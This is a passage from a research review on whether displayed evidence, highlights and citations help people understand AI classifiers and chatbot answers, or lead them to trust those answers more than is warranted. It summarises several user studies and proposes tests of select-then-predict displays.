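None of the aids improved people's guesses. Only the last one clearly helped them reverse answers, mostly because of the word list. The list described the classifier's general behavior, whereas the LIME and integrated-gradients highlights each applied to a single review, like the evidence in a select-then-predict display.

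Participants acted as if the highlighted words controlled the answer. In the LIME group, 57 percent of first deletions and 67 percent of first substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20 percent expected from random editing. Yet this group reversed no more answers than the group without highlights, even during practice. People may have been testing the highlights rather than trusting them, so their edits only suggest what they believed. Arora and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Hase and Bansal in which none of five kinds of explanation clearly helped people predict a text classifier's answers to new examples.

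People make a similar mistake with data other than text. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants saw how much each feature of an applicant had raised or lowered a model's prediction. Four of them inferred from this which way to change the feature. That doesn't follow, because a feature that lowered the prediction at its current value might or might not lower it further if increased. *EUCA* (2021) also reports that some participants assumed importance scores were causal. People can make the reverse mistake too. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people who learned which changes would alter an answer tended to think the features in those changes were the most important, although the explanation didn't rank them.

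*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can trace how a system uses text, which makes it the experiment closest to the second belief. The researchers took reasoning that two language models had written while solving school arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later one. Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions about which of four earlier sentences had affected the later one. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 percent.

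In one problem, a man runs several 60-metre sprints. The sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" led to the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters," though many readers would trace that later sentence to the earlier one that stated the distance.

The failure that Levy and colleagues call universal varied a good deal by model. People scored 38 percent on text from DeepSeek-R1 and 21 percent on text from Qwen3-32B. Deleting a filler phrase can change what a model writes next without changing its solution, so a person could fail the test and still know which facts the solution depended on. The participants were also reading a model's own reasoning rather than evidence that a selector had chosen.

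### The question that nobody seems to have asked

A limited search of the literature found no study that showed people a select-then-predict or selection-inference display and asked whether they took the evidence to be the system's reason. The evidence about this misreading is therefore indirect. Zheng and colleagues used the right kind of system but tested whether its selections could be predicted. The importance ratings came from displays with graded colours, and the editing experiment used classifiers that read the whole input. Newer work has moved towards other kinds of explanation or other questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests predictions made from explanations that language models write in their own words, and *Show me the evidence* (2026) examines how people use source documents when they check an AI system's verdict on a claim.

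A direct test would be fairly simple. Participants could see "clean" highlighted beside "positive", from a system known to follow the "employer" rule, and say whether the label might change if "lift" became "shower" or "employer" became "sister". Anyone who answered no to both would have taken the evidence for the whole cause of the label. Half the participants could see the caption "Reason for this answer" and the other half "Text given to the classifier", which would show how much of the misreading comes from the wording. Asking whether the system chose "positive" before or after it picked out "clean" would test the conflict between the summary and evidence readings that Jacovi and Goldberg described.

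## When displayed evidence earns more trust than it should

Misunderstanding what the word "clean" shows about a hotel system harms a reader mainly by leading them to trust the answer more than the display justifies. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with chatbots that cite web pages, and their results seem to conflict. Displayed evidence made people trust answers that didn't deserve it in some experiments and helped them reject wrong answers in others.

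### What counts as misplaced trust

A display can give a reader good grounds for more confidence in an answer. Trust is misplaced to the extent that confidence rises further than that:

misplaced trust = (rise in the reader's confidence) − (rise that the display justifies)

A display justifies raising a reader's confidence by P(correct | display) − P(correct), the increase in the probability that the answer is correct once the display is known. Suppose a system labels 80 percent of hotel reviews correctly, and 84 percent of those for which it displays "clean". A reader who knows the 80 percent figure sees "clean" and becomes 95 percent confident in the label. The reader's confidence has risen by 15 points, but the display justifies only 4, so the other 11 are misplaced.

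Researchers can rarely calculate how much displayed evidence should raise a reader's confidence, but they can build displays that shouldn't raise it at all. For example, a citation drawn at random from another person's question carries no information about whether this answer is correct, so any confidence it adds is misplaced. The reader's total confidence might still be too low. If they underrate a very accurate system, the citation can move them closer to the truth for a bad reason.

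Experiments on trust measure stated trust (a rating), reliance (acting on the answer), and error detection (rejecting a wrong answer or noticing what is wrong with it). None of these measures shows that a reader took the evidence to be the system's reason, because each result could have other explanations.

| Measure | What a traveller might do | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Rates the label "positive" 9 out of 10 | The display looks professional. |
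| Reliance | Books the room | The traveller has no time to read the review. |
| Error detection | Notices the broken lift and rejects the label | The traveller read the review and never thought about how the system works. |

A reader can also assume that the displayed evidence is the system's only reason, and trust the answer less as a result. Someone who believes the system answered "positive" only because the room was clean may decide that a clean room isn't a good enough reason.

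The most direct evidence on whether people take a cited source to be the reason for an AI system's answer comes from interviews. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Nine treated its responses as containing a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Two of the nine got this impression from the sources, and one said that a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". Three others, all knowledgeable about language models, firmly rejected the idea. So some people make this inference, but 16 interviews are too few to show how common it is, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether the people who made it relied more on the answers.

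### Citations that nobody opened

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ten questions on a website that passed the questions to ChatGPT. The website showed up to three sentences of each answer, with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to the top Google results for the answer, while others saw citations drawn at random from earlier participants' questions. All participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

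Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one citation, and 8.17 for answers with five. In a regression that controlled for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but they did not test whether the rise of 0.13 across all answers was statistically significant. Their reported data imply a standard error of about 0.1 for that figure, based on the group sizes and the standard error of each group, so chance could easily have produced it. The regression also treats one person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

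Some of the rating gap between random and relevant citations probably reflects which people happened to be in each group. The website displayed each citation as a number, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (just under 10 percent). Until then, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. If only the people who checked could react, their ratings would have had to fall by almost 3 points to lower the average by 0.27. But answers whose random citations people checked had an average rating of 7.55, about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations.

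The simple averages better support the paper's broader conclusion. After ChatGPT wrote each answer in the citation groups, the website added citations to it, right or wrong. The presence of citations therefore didn't indicate whether an answer was correct, whatever pages they led to. Trust still rose by about 0.4 points, and for nine answers in ten nobody checked where the citations led.

People who checked a citation gave lower ratings, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. Participants chose when to check, and Ding and colleagues had predicted that people would check because they already distrusted an answer. Participants who checked a random citation did not give noticeably lower ratings to the answers that followed.

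A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, then recruited 4,927 adults who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants read nine of the AI summaries that Google displays above its search results, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. In one comparison, 785 people saw summaries with links to sources and 814 saw the same text without links. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, less than a tenth of the usual spread between ratings, and raised willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points.

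For seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral also made a version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Each person in the group with links saw three answers with a bad link and four without. A bad link lowered trust by only 0.02 points on average, with a margin of error from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.01. Li and Aral describe links as raising trust even when they are invalid or invented, but their design supports a narrower claim, because they changed one link per answer and did not test an answer whose sources were all false.

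The other two answers already contained errors when Google produced them. The answer on how governments fight inflation listed higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Links raised trust in this answer too, although anyone who opened the source could have spotted the mistake from its title.

People shown links spent about six seconds longer on each answer and clicked slightly more often, but this extra attention didn't help them find bad links. People spent the most time on the first answer, yet those whose first answer contained a bad link trusted it no less than the others did.

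Adding links raised trust, but colouring the text lowered it. A separate group saw statements in green where Google had supposedly found similar content, and in orange where it had supposedly found conflicting content or none. Their trust was 0.16 points lower than that of people who saw plain text. Highlights don't automatically raise trust, and readers respond to what they have been told the colours mean.

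### Accurate information about a biased model

Broken links and random citations are misleading, but Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed people only accurate information in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They use "trust junk", a term from earlier work, for displays that increase trust without helping anyone assess the system.

Researchers built a model to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which they need to practise law in the United States. Its only rule was to predict that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicted everyone would pass.

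Each of the 83 participants judged eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's, and short profiles of similar candidates. These short profiles gave real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped conceal the rule.

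People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent. Their average score on a trust questionnaire was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least information. In that least-informed group, 12 of 28 people mentioned possible problems with race or gender, more than in either other group.

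In every condition, the screen showed race and gender alongside many features that the model ignored, so participants could see everything the model used but had no way to tell which features those were. When participants were asked to comment on the model, none fully identified what it relied on, and only three came close. One law student objected that admission-test scores and grades are imperfect guides to who will pass. The student seems to have mistaken the displayed features for the model's reasons and still distrusted the model, so a mistaken idea of a model's reasons doesn't always come with over-trust.

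The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had fewer than 30 people and the experiment used only one model. The fullest display differed from the others in the amount and kind of information, so the experiment can't show which parts of that display persuaded people.

### Sources that helped people reject wrong answers

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 US adults eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional AI called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was wrong half the time. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The table shows the percentage of participants' answers that matched Theta's.

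| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| An explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so participants agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones when the answers came without sources or explanations. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, while adding explanations raised agreement with both.

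When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources led fewer participants to accept its answer but raised participants' rating of how well it had justified that answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. Anyone who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that sources made wrong answers more convincing.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. The table below pools answers with and without explanations and covers only the questions Theta got wrong.

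| What participants had and did | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|
| Had no sources | 19.5% |
| Had sources but opened none | 24.2% |
| Opened at least one source | 37.0% |

People opened a source for a quarter of these wrong answers, and 63 percent of those who did still gave the wrong answer. If the three groups were otherwise alike, people who opened sources would account for a little over half of the total improvement, and those who opened nothing for the rest. But they were probably not alike, since careful people may be more likely both to open a source and to answer correctly. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may encourage slower thinking.

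Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers of this kind 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent when the explanation was consistent. People do detect errors from a display alone, but most missed or ignored a contradiction they could have found with simple arithmetic.

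*Show me the evidence*, the 2026 fact-checking study, put the evidence on the same page as the AI system's verdict. Its 208 participants assessed eight claims, four of which the system had judged wrongly, and decided for each one whether to use the system's prediction or do more research. They could open the two documents the system had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict that quoted the documents, a second read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage.

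Participants used the wrong predictions 39.5 percent of the time with the verdict explanation, 32.1 percent with the uncertainty explanation and 35.5 percent with neither. These differences could be due to chance. With about 70 people in each group, the study could not rule out an increase of a few points, but it found no effect close to the one the researchers had feared based on earlier work. They think explanations that point to specific evidence may make flawed reasoning easier to spot.

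The study can't show that evidence itself reduced reliance on wrong predictions, because every group had it and all but three people opened at least one document. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim. Participants also lost nothing by being cautious, since they could always choose "do more research" without having to do it.

The researchers made each verdict explanation begin by naming the parts of the evidence with "the most impact" on the verdict. But they produced these explanations by asking a language model to justify its verdict from the documents, which doesn't measure impact. One participant wrote of using the explanations to "spot errors in the AI's logic". They had apparently accepted the explanations as an account of the system's reasoning, and this helped them distrust the system.

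Earlier fact-checking experiments showed people highlighted words or similar examples instead of whole documents. According to *Show me the evidence*, Linder and colleagues (2021) found that such explanations did little to help people judge claims, and Lim and Perrault (2024) found that they could lead people to follow plainly wrong advice.

Displays can also include explicit warnings about an answer's weaknesses. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) gave crowdworkers two answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. The better answer drew on relevant passages and covered the topic well, while the other covered only one aspect or came from the language model's memory. Workers then judged the same pair again with truthful explanations attached, such as a warning that an answer had no traceable origin or a list of points it might have missed.

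Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw the explanations and in 165 afterwards. This is a large change, but only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 60 percent of the judgments. No group judged the pairs twice without explanations, and a warning on one of the two answers makes it fairly obvious which one the researchers consider worse. Some workers still went against the explanations, either because they preferred answers that were clearer or more practical or because they considered sources irrelevant to matters of taste.

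### Seeing evidence and checking it

Most of these results make sense if displaying evidence raises readers' trust and reading the evidence corrects it. However, the experiments differed a great deal in what readers could have discovered.

| Experiment | What people could check | Could it reveal the problem? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Web addresses behind numerals | Yes, if the citation was random | Few looked, and trust rose |
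| Li and Aral | Linked pages | Yes, if they opened the bad link | A bad link made almost no difference |
| Correll and colleagues | Charts and similar candidates | Hardly | People followed more of the model's errors |
| Kim and colleagues | Linked pages | Often | People accepted fewer wrong answers |
| *Show me the evidence* | Two documents on the same page | Often | Explanations made no clear difference |

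The first half of this account has good support. Ding and colleagues, and separately Li and Aral, randomly assigned people to see citations or not. Trust was higher with citations in both experiments, although only slightly in the larger one.

The evidence for the second half is weaker, because participants in all these experiments chose whether to check. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park found that people who had opened a citation adopted 57.8 percent of answers when the source matched and 16.1 percent when it was unrelated. Correction would produce this pattern, but the pilot had six participants.

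Participants in the fact-checking study, nearly all of whom read the evidence, used about 36 percent of the wrong predictions, while Theta's users accepted at least 68 percent of its wrong answers. This difference may have little to do with reading the evidence, because Theta's users had to choose one of two answers to questions selected for being misleading, while the fact-checkers could always ask for more research.

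Reading the evidence can correct misplaced trust only if the text shows the problem or contradicts the answer. The bar-exam charts did neither, so studying them longer would probably have made people more confident. The warnings that Łajewska and Balog used stated the problem outright, so readers didn't need to look anything up. To separate the effect of reading from differences between people who choose to read and people who don't, researchers could randomly assign some participants to open the evidence before answering, and independently vary whether it supports the answer.

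### Evidence as an aid to checking the answer

If the benefit comes from reading the evidence, designers could present it only as something to check the answer against, as Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*. They define evidence as information that lets users quickly verify a prediction, and distinguish it from an explanation of why the model made that prediction.

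One example is the sentence "A horror movie that lacks cohesion." A classifier may label it negative because of "horror", since horror films tend to get poor ratings. An explanation of the model should then include that word. The evidence for the label is "lacks cohesion", and this would be the same for any model because it depends on the task.

When the aim is to help people verify an answer, agreement with passages that people have marked is a reasonable test of a selection. Pruthi and colleagues trained their system on 25,000 labelled film reviews, plus 1,200 in which people had marked the evidence. Its selections scored 46.3 out of 100 for overlap with human marks, against 27.7 for a version of FRESH that chose words by attention weights. They did not test whether the selections helped readers catch more mistakes.

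The system classifies the whole text first and extracts evidence afterwards. With x for the text, y for the label and e for the evidence, the two possible orders are:

classify, then extract: P(y | x) × P(e | y, x)

extract, then classify: P(e | x) × P(y | e)

Pruthi and colleagues point out that the second order rests on an assumption: once the evidence is known, the rest of the text makes no difference to the label. Their own system doesn't need this assumption to classify a review. But a reader who verifies the label from the evidence alone does need it, because the check works only if

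P(y | e) = P(y | x)

One of their examples satisfies this condition, because a photograph with a hamster in one small patch is correctly labelled "hamster" whatever the rest of it contains. They also suggest that a single sentence in a long clinical note may confirm a diagnosis, but a later sentence might report a test that ruled it out. The hotel review clearly fails the condition. Someone who reads only "clean" will probably agree with the label "positive", but may not after also reading "the lift was broken".

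The proposal therefore fails when the omitted information matters, as it does for all evidence that further information can overturn. A reader can study the evidence carefully, correctly find that it supports the answer, and still approve a mistake.

A system that extracts evidence to suit its label makes such mistakes harder to catch. In another of Pruthi and colleagues' examples, a reviewer reports that critics found a film "unfunny and dreadfully boring", then disagrees and recommends it. Their system can extract evidence for either label from this review. If it wrongly labelled the review negative and displayed the critics' words, a reader would see a quotation that seems to confirm the label. Pruthi and colleagues suggest examining the evidence for each label when a text supports both. With "clean" and "broken" side by side, the reader of the hotel review would at least know that the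 evidence was mixed.

Checking single answers also reveals little about how the system will behave next time. A reader who sees "lacks cohesion" will rightly accept the label "negative" without learning that the classifier marks down horror films. Some answers can't be verified from evidence at all. Nothing in a candidate's profile could confirm that they will pass a future exam, so people judging the biased model could assess only whether the prediction seemed reasonable.

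### From citations to systems with a real bottleneck

None of these trust experiments used a select-then-predict system. In such a system, the nearest equivalent of a random citation is a selection unrelated to the answer, such as a full stop. Readers would notice that immediately, whereas participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment had to move the mouse to see that a citation was irrelevant.

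The effect of seeing evidence probably carries over to select-then-predict systems, since it appeared before people knew anything about the sources. It could be larger there, because the designer can truthfully state that the component that answered received only the displayed words. Readers may take this to mean that nothing else affected the answer, and trust the answer more. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same highlighted words and giving the statement to only one group.

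Checking the evidence helps readers less with select-then-predict systems. Kim and colleagues obtained sources for Theta's wrong answers by asking a search engine why the wrong answer was right. The links still led to whole web pages, which mostly contained accurate information, so a reader could find facts that contradicted Theta. When a select-then-predict system gives a wrong answer, the few words it displays will often seem to support that answer. Rereading "clean" confirms only that the guest wrote it. The traveller has to read the rest of the review to find the broken lift, which is the work the display was meant to save.

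Designers can make evidence easier to check by keeping the full text close to it. In the fact-checking study, where the documents were on the same page, most people opened all of them. Kim and colleagues' participants, who had to follow links, opened a source only about a quarter of the time. The two studies differed in other ways, including the task, but a reader is surely more likely to notice that a highlighted word has been taken out of context if the whole review is beside it.

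The fact-checking study also comes closest to a real bottleneck. Its model received a claim and two documents. Participants could read all the text the model had been given about the claim, but they could not see which other documents existed. The researchers picked the pairs from a public dataset to suit the experiment, and no trained selector had an incentive to choose documents that would produce a particular verdict. The results therefore suggest how well people judge an answer when someone has chosen the evidence in good faith, but not how well they would do against a dominant selector.
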